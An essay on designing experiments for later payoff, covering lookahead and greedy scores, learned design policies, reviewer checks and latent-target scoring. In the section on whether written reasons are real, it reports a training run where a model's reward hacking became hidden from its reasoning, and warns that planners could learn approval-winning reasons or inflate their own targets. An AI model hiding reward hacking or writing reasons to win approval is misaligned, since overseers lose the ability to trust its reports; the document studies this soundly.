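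*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies the general case, in which the experimenter chooses the experiments and somebody else applies a fixed rule to the data. It shows that the experimenter's expected loss is the loss under the best possible use of the data plus an "incompatibility cost" for the rule's departure from that use. More information can therefore increase the expected loss. Suppose a regulator withdraws a product whenever the probability of contamination reaches 60%, and that a missed contamination counts as a loss of 1 and a needless withdrawal as a loss of 9. At even odds with no data, the regulator does nothing, and the expected loss is 0.5. Running D raises the expected loss to 1.5, because a positive result moves the probability to 70% and triggers a withdrawal. Running C and M together would bring it to zero.

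In one of their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones, the consumer suspects four of them, and the consumer accepts only when at least 80% sure that the batch is good. A policy trained with the consumer's rule learned what would persuade this consumer, and it made 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones. A policy trained on the manufacturer's own beliefs made 15% there, and when it could stop early, it convinced the consumer on fewer than 1% of batches.

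A reviewer who approves experiments based on earlier results is in much the same position as the consumer, because a planner trained on a committee's past decisions could learn which results lead the committee to approve the next step. Iqbal and Rainforth identify a partial safeguard. Decision makers who see all the data, share the experimenter's model of how results arise, and choose what is best by their own beliefs cannot expect to do worse than they would with no data. But they may still miss a better result. In the scarce-sample example, the committee ended up with 0.2 bits when it could have had 0.219.

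Sometimes the later experiment depends on someone else's decision. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a regulator who subsidises a developer's trials and, after each one, either approves the product or asks for more evidence. A developer in that position can't work out the continuation value of a trial without forecasting what the regulator will decide.

The same difficulty arises between laboratories. If one laboratory owns the reference sample and another runs the instrument, C is worth 1 bit only if the other laboratory runs M, and nothing if that laboratory has already calibrated. *MD-BED* studies teams of experimenters who share a question but choose experiments separately. It proves that if their results are independent once the answer is known, their separate scores add up to more than the team learns, and the excess is exactly the overlap between their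 results. C and M don't meet that condition, because anyone who knows the answer can work out either result from the other, and their separate scores add up to less than the team learns. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls such signals informational complements.

*MD-BED* simulated three designers that shared twelve measurements to locate two hidden sources. Designers trained together scored 8.45 on the paper's measure of pooled information, against 7.18 for designers trained separately, even though each jointly trained designer learned less individually. A reviewer who scored only one site's requests would therefore have preferred the separately trained designers, which were worse for the team. A single designer with all twelve measurements did best, at 9.81, partly because it could base each choice on all earlier results. A claim that depends on another group should therefore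 include what that group has agreed to run and whether it will share its results along the way.

### The objection that some future can justify any experiment

A sceptical reviewer may object that a proposer with enough imagination can find a future payoff for anything, and the formula does allow this. Imagine an instrument that inverts its signal whenever a coin toss came up heads. Its reading settles the question only if the result of the toss is known, and is useless otherwise, so the toss has a continuation value of 1 bit, the same as C. C differs from the toss because the laboratory has an instrument that may invert its signal, but none that depends on a coin.

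The objection therefore has most force against proposals that leave out such details. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the philosopher Charles Peirce argued that researchers should require verifiable predictions from every hypothesis. By that standard, a proposal that claims a future payoff should name the later experiment, the unknown that connects the two experiments, and a date, and the proposer should commit to all three in advance. Otherwise, if M disappoints, the proposer can name some other experiment that C will help with, or say that the benefit will take longer, so the claim can never fail.

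How much a proposal can specify depends on what it is for.

| Proposal | What it should name | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The measurement that needs it and how long the setting will hold | A repeat check before the measurement gives a different answer |
| Pilot study | The full study, with thresholds for stopping, adjusting and going ahead | Results in the stopping range |
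| New instrument | Its first experiment, the accuracy needed and a completion date | It misses the accuracy or the date |
| General capacity | How many experiments will use it, what each will save, and when to count | Too few experiments use it, or they save too little |

The calibration is the easiest of these to test, because the laboratory can measure the reference sample again just before M. A pilot study is more complicated, because a bad result refutes the forecast that a full study will follow but may also prevent a full study that would have failed. The proposal for a pilot should therefore put a value on both a good result and a bad one. A reviewer can also compare the predicted payoff of a whole plan with what it delivered.

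Medical researchers already use progression criteria for this, which set out before a pilot starts which results would justify a full trial. *The ASK trial*, a pilot study on access to kidney transplants from living donors, set green, amber and red ranges. Randomising at least half of eligible patients counted as green and fewer than a quarter as red, and mostly red results would almost certainly mean that a full trial was not feasible. The protocol for *Feasibility, Safety, and Preliminary Efficacy of Median Nerve Stimulation for Cognitive Dysfunction* also sets numerical thresholds, including an 80% retention rate, but missing one leads only to a careful review of what to change. This is a weaker commitment, because the protocol names no result that would rule out the full trial.

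Researchers may plan to continue even after missing a firm threshold. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) examined 37 completed pilots that reported such criteria. Only 17 had strictly met all of them, yet 30 reported an intention to proceed to a full trial. Some teams may have had good reasons to continue, such as a fixable problem with recruitment. But across the 160 completed and planned pilots in the review, only 28% gave a rationale for any of their criteria, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether a missed threshold mattered. A reviewer should ask for the reasoning behind a threshold as well as the number.

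Building an instrument takes longer, and the laboratory gives up other experiments in the meantime. Suppose a new instrument takes as long to build as nine runs of D and then makes one perfect measurement. The alternative, ten runs of D, yields 0.678 bits, so even a perfect instrument gains only 0.322 bits on this question. *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer, 2026) counts new instruments among the indirect gains of an experiment and suggests that continuity with existing practice is a sign that costs will stay under control. One example is the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, whose failure one analyst blamed largely on its site, which had poor infrastructure and no existing accelerators. A reviewer can therefore ask what similar instruments the builders have already made.

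General capacity, such as more computing power or a broad collection of samples, is the hardest case, because its value may lie in experiments that nobody has thought of. Fischer gives the example of Penzias and Wilson, whose radio antenna picked up the cosmic microwave background, a result that no proposal could have named beforehand. Peirce offers a more workable measure in *§23. Economy of Research*, where knowledge that leads to other knowledge gains value in proportion to the expense it saves. If a sample collection costs as much as twenty runs of D and saves one run per project, it yields a net saving only if more than twenty projects use it. The reviewer can set a date and count the projects that have used the collection by then.

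If the proposer can't offer even a count, the reviewer has no claim about information to check. The committee may still pay for the capacity as an ordinary spending decision with a cap. But that decision shouldn't count as approval of the experiments the capacity later makes possible, since the committee hasn't seen them.

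## What a learned design policy can and cannot say about its choices

A lookahead calculation compares the options and records the best one, so a proposal for C can name M as the later experiment. A neural network trained to propose experiments may return only C. The laboratory then cannot fill in the later experiment or the enabling quantity on the form, even if C is the right choice. How much of this missing information a reviewer can recover depends on how the developers trained the network and what they kept afterwards.

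### Training on simulated campaigns

Deep Adaptive Design, the method of Foster and colleagues, began the line of work on learned design policies. Its policy is a network trained before the first real experiment. The computer draws an answer from the prior, for example that the compound is present, and treats it as the truth. The network starts with an empty record. It picks an experiment, the model simulates a result given that answer, and both go into the record. This repeats until the simulated campaign has used up its budget. The computer then scores the finished record, adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the score, and starts again with a new answer.

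The score is the same comparison of the true answer with L others that limits reported gains to log₂(L + 1) bits, now applied to a whole record h. With θ₀ for the true answer and θ₁ to θ_L for the others,

score = log₂ [ p(h | θ₀) / ( (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ p(h | θ_ℓ) ) ], summing over ℓ = 0 to L

The average score over many simulated campaigns is a lower bound on the total expected information gain, and it approaches the true total as L, the number of extra answers, grows. Suppose the network runs C and then M. Whatever the two results are, the record has probability one half under the true answer and zero under the other. If L is 1, the extra answer has an even chance of matching the true answer. The score is 0 bits if it matches and 1 bit if it doesn't, so the average is 0.5 bits, although the true total is 1 bit. With ten extra answers, the average rises to 0.93 bits.

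This score is for the whole campaign. Training never calculates how much C contributed or what anyone should believe after seeing C's result. Foster and colleagues deliberately left out these calculations to save time.

The network's weights stay fixed during the real campaign, and each choice takes one pass through it. One part of the network converts each past experiment and its result into a list of numbers, and another part converts the sum of those lists into the next design. In a simulated search for two hidden signal sources, the network made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while a greedy method that updated its probabilities for the source locations at each step took about two and a half hours. The network's choices also yielded more information, scoring at least 10.9 on the paper's information scale against at most 9.1 for the greedy method. But the network doesn't compute the probability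 that a source is in a given place or the gain from the chosen measurement, so a reviewer has no stored reason to inspect.

In a small enough problem, people can work out for themselves why a policy makes its choices. Foster and colleagues trained a network to find one source on a line, most likely near 0, with two measurements. The greedy rule measures first at 0 and then on either side with equal probability. The network measures first at about −0.4 and then searches to the right of that point, which gains more information in total. This strategy is easy to see because a two-step policy consists of one starting point and one curve, which fit on a graph, while a policy for 30 measurements in a plane can't be graphed this way. By symmetry, starting at +0.4 and searching to the left would work equally well, so nothing in the problem explains why the network starts on the negative side.

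### A critic that predicts the total

The original Deep Adaptive Design needs experiments with continuous settings, such as a position or a dose, so it couldn't choose among C, M and D. *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. After each simulated experiment, the program's reward is the resulting change in the score above, so the rewards add up to the score for the whole campaign. A version that gave the whole reward at the end did worse on all three test problems.

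Their training method also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the total reward still to come if the program runs a given experiment now and follows its policy afterwards. Developers who keep the critic can use it to score a single choice. For the laboratory, an accurate critic with a good policy would return 1 bit for C, 1 bit for M and 0.219 bits for D, the same totals as the lookahead calculation.

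The reviewer can split the critic's number once, by recomputing the greedy score. C gains 0 bits now, so the whole 1 bit must come later. But the number doesn't show which experiment will supply it. A test that settled the question immediately would also score 1 bit, and it would keep that value if the campaign halted the next day, when C would be worth nothing. (Developers can train a critic to split its forecast by time step, which makes the forecast easier to test.)

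Giving up a readable score doesn't always yield more information. The policy from Blau and colleagues scored at least 11.7 on the search for two sources, compared with at least 11.0 for Deep Adaptive Design. But on a problem about how fast predators eat their prey, the learned policy scored 4.46 and two greedy methods scored 4.52 and 4.40. The paper suggests that the greedy methods may have benefited from computing explicit beliefs after each experiment, or that planning ahead may help little on this problem, but it does not establish which. The learned policy was much faster, but the slower greedy method took only 81 seconds per choice, and each predator experiment lasts 24 hours. A laboratory with that problem would do better to use the greedy method and give the reviewer its scores.

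### Three kinds of opacity

A reviewer of a learned policy can lack three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| What is missing | Example | What the reviewer can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A score for the single choice | Deep Adaptive Design returns C and nothing else | Compare C with D |
| A breakdown of the score | A critic returns 1 bit for C | See that the payoff depends on M |
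| A link from the score to the assumptions | A critic trained with a 50% chance of inversion | Find the break-even chance of inversion |

The missing link to the assumptions is the easiest to overlook, because a critic's number looks like the output of a calculation. In the lookahead calculation, a reviewer can change the chance of inversion to 20% and see that M becomes the greedy choice and that calibrating first has no net advantage. The reviewer can't make that change in a trained critic, because the 50% chance was assumed in the simulations used to train it and is reflected only in its weights. At deployment, the critic's only inputs are the record and a candidate experiment.

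To find a break-even value, the laboratory would have to train new networks, each with a different assumed chance of inversion, and compare them. Differences between the networks could then come from randomness in training as well as from the assumed chance. Foster and colleagues trained 16 networks on the two-source problem, and the networks' total scores hardly varied, which suggests that totals are stable enough to compare. This is weaker evidence that individual choices are stable, because networks that start at −0.4 and +0.4 would have the same total.

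### A search tree that nobody can read

An explicit tree search has none of these gaps in principle. Each branch records an experiment, a possible result, the probability of that result and the information gained, and a reviewer can recompute any of these from the model. But the four-step search described earlier, with three possible results per experiment, has about 13 million branches, and checking one per second without a break would take five months.

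The contingent plan is much shorter than the full tree because it keeps only the chosen experiment for each possible record. With three possible outcomes per experiment, a four-step plan contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments, which a committee could read in an afternoon. A ten-step plan contains 29,524. Reviewers can't tell from even the short plan whether it beats the alternatives, because the evidence is in the branches it leaves out. But a second program can recompute the whole tree, and a reviewer can check a random sample of branches by hand. A network's weights can't be checked one by one in a comparable way.

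### Asking the training model afterwards

A laboratory that trained its network on simulated campaigns still has the model that simulated them. The reviewer can use it to compute the expected information gain of C and D, as for any greedy choice. They can then simulate a few thousand campaigns that start with C, let the network choose the remaining experiments, and average the totals. In the log of these campaigns, the reviewer would see that M follows C every time and could identify M as the later experiment.

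This check is fairly quick to run. At 0.05 seconds per campaign, the network would need under two minutes for the 2,048 simulated campaigns that Foster and colleagues used to evaluate it. Simulating and scoring the results would take additional time. The check gives a score for the single choice and a rough breakdown of where the information comes from.

Simulating the plan is less helpful for testing assumptions. If the reviewer simulated the same plan with a 20% chance of inversion, C followed by M would still gain 1 bit, so the reviewer would not see that M had become the better first experiment.

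Comparing C with an alternative can also mislead. A network that always opens with C has had little or no training in continuing from D. If the reviewer forces D as the first experiment, the network might follow it with M, which is useless without a calibration. Starting with D would then appear to be worth 0.119 bits in total instead of 0.219, and C's advantage would appear to be 0.881 bits instead of 0.781. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when restricting a trained policy to permitted experiments produces records unlike those in its training. A fair comparison needs a planner, or a policy trained to continue from D, to choose the experiments that follow D.

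The model may also be wrong. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) points out that training relies on the model twice, once to generate the practice campaigns and once to score them. A reviewer who queries the model afterwards relies on it a third time. If the instrument drifts in a way the model leaves out, the reviewer can't discover this from the model's output.

Simulation doesn't show how the weights produced the choice. For most approvals this probably matters little, because the reviewer mainly needs to know whether C is worth running, and simulation can show that if the model is sound and the comparison is fair.

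### Retraining during the campaign

Step-DAD, the method of Hedman and colleagues, updates its design network partway through a campaign, using the real results so far. A network from Deep Adaptive Design chooses the first experiments. Step-DAD then computes a posterior from their results, treats it as the new prior, and trains the network further on simulations of the remaining experiments. This works because, by the chain rule, the best policy for the remaining steps depends only on the record so far.

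In a ten-measurement search for one source, updating the policy after the sixth measurement raised the score from about 7.0 to 7.8. The update took 2,500 training steps, compared with 50,000 for the original network, and even about a minute of computing brought a useful improvement. On a set of 20 questions about how people value delayed rewards, the score rose from 4.8 to 6.7. Updates near or just after the middle of a campaign helped most, because by then there was enough data to learn from and there were still enough experiments left to benefit.

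The method is also less sensitive to a wrong prior. As Hedman and colleagues moved the true source further from where the training prior placed it, the information from the original network fell almost to zero, while the updated network still yielded some. In a third problem, about how people compare baskets of goods, the original network did worse than a greedy method, scoring at most 11.5 against about 13.3. With an update it scored at least 13.9, but the greedy score was uncertain enough that the two may be equal.

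The update again gives a reviewer a stated set of beliefs, at one point in the campaign, and a prediction of the information still to come that accounts for the real results. The reviewer can check whether those beliefs seem reasonable before the work continues. After the update, a network again chooses each experiment without attaching a score. The update also changes the network, so a committee that approved the original has not approved the one that chooses the later experiments. In the laboratory's campaign of two experiments, the first chance to update comes after C, when the reviewer has already made the decision.

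### Planning again before each choice

The 2026 method of Guo and colleagues builds a small search tree before every experiment. A trained policy suggests a starting plan, and a second network approximates the beliefs that would follow each imagined result. An optimiser then adjusts all the experiments in the tree together to increase the total expected gain. The laboratory runs only the first experiment, records the real result and plans again.

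The table shows results from one of the tests, a version of the baskets problem in which a budget limits how much the baskets can change from one question to the next.

| Method | Information before the budget ran out | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no lookahead | 5.26 | 10 |
| Planner, one experiment ahead | 7.03 | 19 |
| Planner, three experiments ahead | 6.36 | 29 |
| Policy of Blau and colleagues | 4.93 | 0.002 |

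Looking further ahead seems to have made the plan worse, although the uncertainty ranges for the two lookahead planners overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the approximate beliefs accumulate along the branches. If so, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a longer forecast is a more careful one. In other tests with a large budget, lookahead brought no clear benefit over the version without it.

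These trees are small enough for a reviewer to read. With two imagined results per experiment, a planner that looks three experiments ahead has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 experiments in its tree, each with an estimated gain. The reviewer therefore gets both a score and a breakdown of it. However, the tree stays small because the planner samples only one or two results from a continuous range, so the real result will almost never be one that the reviewer saw in the tree. The second experiment in the tree is also provisional, because the planner starts again after the first result.

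The reviewer can also change some assumptions. The planner can work under new limits on cost or permitted experiments without retraining, so a committee that expects to refuse a later measurement can exclude it and see whether the first choice changes. The published optimiser suits continuous settings, so C, M and D would need a different one. The beliefs used to calculate each gain still come from a trained network. Changing the chance of inversion would probably mean retraining that network, and the number at each branch is only as accurate as the network's approximation.

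### Language models that write reasons first

Unlike any of these networks, a language model can write down its reasons for choosing an experiment. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason in writing before each choice. Their main test was Twenty Questions, a game that psychologists also use to study how people search for information. The model asks questions about a hidden animal, and each answer is yes, no or maybe.

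A separate model supplies the reward. It starts from a fixed list of 200 animals, all equally likely, and GPT-5 estimates how probable each answer would be for each animal. From these figures the training program computes the question's expected information gain over the list. The reward for a question can also include later questions:

return = gain now + γ × gain from the next question + γ² × gain from the one after, and so on for K questions

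With K = 1, this reward is the greedy score. The versions that looked further ahead used γ = 0.5, so the next question's information counted half. With K = 2 and the same γ, the laboratory's C would score 0.5 bits and D would score 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.100 = 0.169 bits. C stays ahead unless γ falls below 0.132. The chance that the campaign continues has the same break-even value because it also multiplies the later gain. To save computation, the training follows only the most likely answer to each question, so it ignores what the model would do after an unlikely one.

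The model trained with the one-step reward solved more games than the untrained one, both on animals and on three subjects it had not trained on. It took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for a method that estimates information gains during play. A medical version, trained on guessing diseases, asked better questions in simulated consultations. A separate model that read the transcripts diagnosed four more cases correctly out of 95 in dermatology and five more out of 92 in other specialties. These gains are encouraging but could be due to chance.

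Looking ahead made less difference in this game. In a separate simulation, GPT-5 proposed four possible questions at various points in a game and played out eight continuations of each. Choosing the question with the best immediate gain left an average of 28.0 animals after two questions, compared with 25.8 when choosing by the estimated gain over two. After three questions, the figures were 20.3 and 18.0. Early in the game, the best immediate question was also the best over a longer horizon only 20% to 40% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because estimates from eight continuations are noisy and two random picks from four candidates would agree 25% of the time. If the simulation used the same continuations to pick the questions and to measure the results, the gap between 28.0 and 25.8 is also somewhat too large.

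The trained models showed an even smaller benefit. Over three questions, the model trained with K = 2 gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the one trained with K = 1. For comparison, the K = 1 model gains about 0.48 bits per question in a full game. A reviewer of a Twenty Questions player would lose little by insisting on greedy questions.

The result was very different in a task built to resemble the calibration. There were 32 possible diseases and 24 tests for them, but only eight of the tests worked in any given case. One further test showed which eight worked but gave no information about the disease. A model trained with K = 2 learned to run that test first almost every time. It could identify the disease in 3.1% of cases after one test and 75.0% after five, compared with 5.2% and 30.2% for a model trained with K = 1. These figures come from a single training run of each model.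 Kriz and colleagues turned off written reasoning for this task, so there is no written reason for the model's choice in their clearest example of a model choosing an experiment for its later value.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Suppose a language model writes that the laboratory should run C because M can't be interpreted until someone knows whether the instrument inverts. This explanation names the later experiment and the enabling quantity, as the form requires. But it is evidence of how the model chose C only if the choice depended on the explanation.

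The training method of Kriz and colleagues doesn't ensure that the model explains its questions correctly. The reward depends on the question and the record, and the reasoning affects it only by changing which question the model asks. A mistaken explanation therefore gets the same reward as a correct one if both lead to the same question. Writing out the reasoning does seem to help the model choose well, because a model trained to ask questions without it did worse in all four subjects, but the useful part of the text may not be the stated reason.

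The text can also leave out an assumption that shaped the choice. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list that contained only mammals, it solved 16.7% of animal games, compared with 41.3% for a model trained on a varied list of the same size. Asking whether the animal is a mammal is a good opening question, but it was worth almost nothing in training because the answer was always yes. The list caused the failure, and nothing in the training required the model to mention it, so a reviewer would have to ask the developers for the list.

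Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's written thoughts. The developers were looking for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

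The run involved a different kind of task, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a planner's reasons would be wrong. It does show that text can become less informative when training rewards how it reads. The method of Kriz and colleagues avoids that direct pressure because it doesn't grade the text. A committee could accidentally bring the pressure back if it relied on the written reasons when approving experiments and developers then trained a planner on those approvals. The planner would learn to write reasons that win approval.

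A written reason can be useful even if it played no part in the choice. The claim that M needs C is about the instrument, so the reviewer can check it with the same calculation no matter who wrote it. If C followed by M gains 1 bit under a sound model, the proposal is right about how informative the experiment is.

The real reason matters more when the committee has forbidden some uses of the results. Suppose again that the compound marks a donor's illness, which the laboratory must not find out, and that the model selects C, with instrument maintenance as the stated reason. The reviewer can rerun the selection with M removed from the list of permitted experiments and everything else unchanged. If the model no longer selects C, maintenance was not a sufficient reason. If it still selects C, that is some evidence for the stated reason, but the reviewer should repeat the test, removing any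 other experiment that could use the calibration to reveal the illness.

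## Restating a future payoff as information gained now

The calibration, C, scores 0 bits because the score counts only information about the compound. The target is the set of quantities whose uncertainty the score measures, and the laboratory can add the enabling quantity, whether the instrument inverts, to that set. C then scores immediately for the information it gives about the instrument, and the reviewer can check it like any greedy choice.

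### Scoring the compound and the inversion together

The compound is either present or absent, and the instrument either inverts its readings or doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. C rules out two of the four, so it provides 1 bit. M, the sensitive measurement, also provides 1 bit, because a high reading leaves only "present, not inverting" and "absent, inverting". D, the direct assay, still provides information only about the compound.

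| Experiment | Score on the compound (bits) | Score on the pair (bits) | Score on the pair after C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, direct assay | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| C, calibration | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M, sensitive measurement | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A greedy rule that scores the pair therefore runs C and M, in either order, which is the same plan that lookahead finds. The reviewer can recompute the whole table by hand.

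The pair score also gives the safer order when inversion is less likely. If the chance of inversion is 20%, C scores 0.722 bits and M still scores 1 bit, so the rule puts M first.

However, the pair score does not depend on how many experiments remain, so C still scores higher than D when there is money for only one. C also scores higher when the committee is certain to refuse M. The laboratory can fix the first problem by scoring its last experiment on the compound alone. The second still requires a contingent plan, so the reviewer should ask for one even when the score looks greedy.

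Wrong beliefs about the inversion can also lead the laboratory to the wrong answer. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) studies nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that affect the data but are not what the experimenter wants to know. It shows that a learner that scores experiments only on what they reveal about the target can move towards the wrong answer if its beliefs about the nuisance parameters are wrong. Suppose the laboratory puts the chance of inversion at 10% and the instrument does invert. One reading from M then makes the laboratory 90% confident of the wrong answer, and C would correct it. Sloman and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma over how to divide a limited budget between the two kinds of unknown.

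Sengupta found a practical case in a guessing game with 111 items, in which language models answered the questions. A three-step planner fitted to one model's answers identified 48% to 50% of items when the same model answered, but only 18% to 19% when a different one did. A planner that treated the answering model's identity as one more unknown identified 44% to 47% of items, whichever model answered.

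### Label scores and latent scores

Sengupta's paper is the most direct test of this idea. In it, a system asks questions before predicting a label. A label score is the information that the next answer is expected to give about the label. A latent score is the information expected about a hidden cause that produces both the label and the answers. In the laboratory, the label corresponds to whether the compound is present, and the hidden cause is the pair.

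Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the paper's theorems. The theorem about searches shorter than k steps also shows when a label score can't rank questions. If no set of fewer than k answers changes the odds on the label, every question scores zero until the system is one answer short of k. C and M are an example with k = 2. The theorem no longer applies once D is on the list, because D changes the odds by itself. The label score then ranks D first, which is the wrong choice.

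A latent score avoids this problem when the cause determines the label and the answers are independent of one another given the cause. Under those conditions, the theorem shows that if no single question gives information about the cause, no sequence of questions does either, and the system should stop. So whenever any question is worth asking, at least one has a positive latent score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the question with the highest score is a good one.

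Sengupta tested the scores on CUBE-NM, a task that Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed for *AFABench* to expose short-sighted rules. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and has a context, which selects a block of ten features. Only that block contains the three digits that identify the class. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that the cost of a greedy policy on this task grows in proportion to the number of contexts, while that of a policy that plans ahead stays constant.

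In the noisy version, the system earns and loses points as in the context tasks described earlier, and it may decline to predict. The noiseless version allows exactly seven questions and measures accuracy. One search step in the table evaluates one possible answer to one candidate question.

| Rule | Points per case, noisy | Search steps, noisy | Accuracy, noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | −0.078 | 1,683 | 56.0% |
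| Latent score | −0.054 | 1,533 | 96.0% |
| Latent score with stopping | 0.043 | 1,573 | Not applicable |
| Latent score with stopping and rollout | 0.062 | 61,110 | 86.0% |
| Two-step search | 0.028 | 14,856 | 77.5% |
| Three-step search | 0.065 | 738,271 | 80.5% |

The plain latent score loses points in the noisy version because it asks as many questions as it is allowed, even when asking them takes away more points than the answers add. The stopping rule fixes this by calculating the value of the rest of the sequence for the label and stopping if that value is zero. The rollout version tries every first question, follows each with the latent score's sequence, and picks the best. It came within 0.003 points of three-step search, a difference that could be due to chance, with about a twelfth of the work.

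The noiseless column makes the latent score look better than it is. The searches in the table aimed at the fitted model's most probable class, but a separate classifier made the final prediction. When Sengupta aimed three-step search at that classifier instead, the search reached 100% accuracy but took about 6,600 times as much work as the latent score. With other classifiers on the same cases, its accuracy fell to 88.5%, compared with 95.9% for the latent score. The safest reading is that the latent score nearly matches a good search on this task.

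These results depend on the context being part of the hidden cause. Sengupta also fitted a general-purpose model that had to learn the structure from data. When cross-validation chose the model's size, planning with the latent score still queried the context first and reached 89% accuracy. A criterion that penalises complexity more heavily chose a model too small to represent the context. Every planner using that model, including three-step search, scored between 41% and 47%, because looking further ahead can't make up for an enabling quantity that is missing from the model.

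It is unclear how often this matters outside designed tasks. On nine real datasets, three-step search beat two-step search by an average of 0.010 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

### An irrelevant quantity in the target

Suppose the sample tube came from one of four equally likely batches, unrelated to the compound or the instrument, and someone adds the batch to the target. Reading the batch code now scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for C or M, so a greedy rule selects it first. One experiment then remains, and the rule selects C or M. Either way, the laboratory ends up with 0 bits about the compound, whereas running D twice would give 0.219 bits. With three experiments, the laboratory would still run both C and M, and would use only one experiment on the irrelevant quantity.

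Sengupta proves that the same failure occurs in a problem with almost the same structure. The label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, and a further question reveals an irrelevant four-valued quantity. With two questions, each deducting c points, the latent score earns 1 − 2c points if the cause contains only the two bits, but 0 if the cause also includes the irrelevant quantity. Adding rollout doesn't help, because every simulated sequence continues with the irrelevant question. Two-step search on the label earns 1 − 2c in both cases.

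The extra quantity can be harder to spot than a batch code. Suppose the target includes whether the next run of D will be wrong. D's result then removes one full bit of uncertainty about the compound and the error together, so its score rises from 0.119 to 1 bit, level with C and M, even though the assay has not improved. When Sengupta recorded the noise of the three most uncertain questions in this way, both latent rules with stopping earned 0 points on all 160 fits of the noisy task. Recording an irrelevant question with eight possible answers reduced the rollout version's points by 58%.

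Context parity, where a context bit selects which of two blocks of bits determines the label, shows how much the description matters. Sengupta's fitted model treated the full list of features as the hidden cause. Under that description, with two bits per block and no noise, every feature scores 1 bit, so the context bit scores no higher than the others. Across the fitted models, the rollout version scored 0.375 points, compared with 0.784 for a search over the full series of questions.

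A smaller description records only the context, the contents of the selected block and the label. The context still scores 1 bit, but each other feature scores only 0.5 bits, because half the time it belongs to the wrong block. With this description and the true probabilities, the latent score with stopping matched the full search in all eight settings. For three-bit blocks, it took 170 search steps, compared with 3,262 for the full search. Sengupta supplied the smaller description by hand, so the result doesn't show that a system could find it.

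A related problem arises in choosing training data. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that a widely used score, which measures information about all of a model's parameters, can select data with little relevance to the predictions that people want. It proposes scoring information about those predictions instead. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), the newer score clearly beat random selection in cases where the older one did not. But the target can also be too narrow. A laboratory that applied this method strictly would score only information about the compound and go back to choosing D.

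One compromise is to include the extra unknowns with a lower weight. Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) do this for a model's settings, such as how strongly each input affects the output, in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*. They prove that adding information about the settings and information about the predictions with equal weight amounts to scoring them jointly, and warn that the larger term will then dominate. Their method weights information about the settings by how much the settings reveal about the predictions. In tests with few rounds of data, it was the only method that consistently ranked in the top two for both accuracy and calibration.

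A single weight can't distinguish a useful setting from a useless one, though. If the laboratory applied this method one experiment at a time and counted both the inversion and the batch as settings, it would run M first. The inversion would then fully determine the answer, so the weight would rise to 1, and reading the batch code would score 2 bits, while C would score 1.

The reviewer therefore has to judge whether each quantity belongs in the target, and a simple calculation helps. The reviewer first assumes that the laboratory already knows every extra quantity on the list, and scores each experiment on the compound alone. They then treat one quantity as unknown again and check whether any score falls. With the inversion and the batch both known, M scores 1 bit. If the inversion becomes unknown, M's score falls to 0, so the inversion belongs in the target. If the batch becomes unknown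 instead, no score changes, so the reviewer can remove it.

Removing quantities from the full list is better than adding them one at a time. If two switches could each invert the signal, knowing only one would leave M at 0 bits, so a reviewer who tested each switch alone would wrongly reject both.

This judgement is often easier than forecasting a campaign, because it concerns how the instrument works now. A system that writes its own target can still abuse the method by adding whatever an experiment reveals to the target, which raises that experiment's score. Sengupta found that when cross-validation set the model's size, none of 160 fits led a planner to open with the irrelevant questions. The risk came from targets that were oversized or written by hand, and a target written for a proposal is likely to be one of those.

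### Checking the latent score against exact values

The total information a plan gives about the compound does not depend on what else is in the target. C followed by M yields 1 bit, two runs of D yield 0.219 bits, and reading the batch code before calibrating yields 0, whether or not the target includes the batch. Sengupta proves more generally that moving a question's noise into the hidden cause leaves the exact value of every plan unchanged. In the simulations, adding an irrelevant quantity to the cause changed these values by no more than rounding error.

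A reviewer can use this to catch a bad target. Sengupta's version, called the witness rule, runs once before the first question. It calculates the exact value, for the label, of the plan that the latent score with rollout would follow. It then does the same for some simpler plans, each of which starts with one question and, depending on the answer, either stops or continues with the best fixed set of further questions. If the value of a simpler plan is more than 0.002 points higher, the planner drops the latent score and runs a full search to the depth of that simpler plan.

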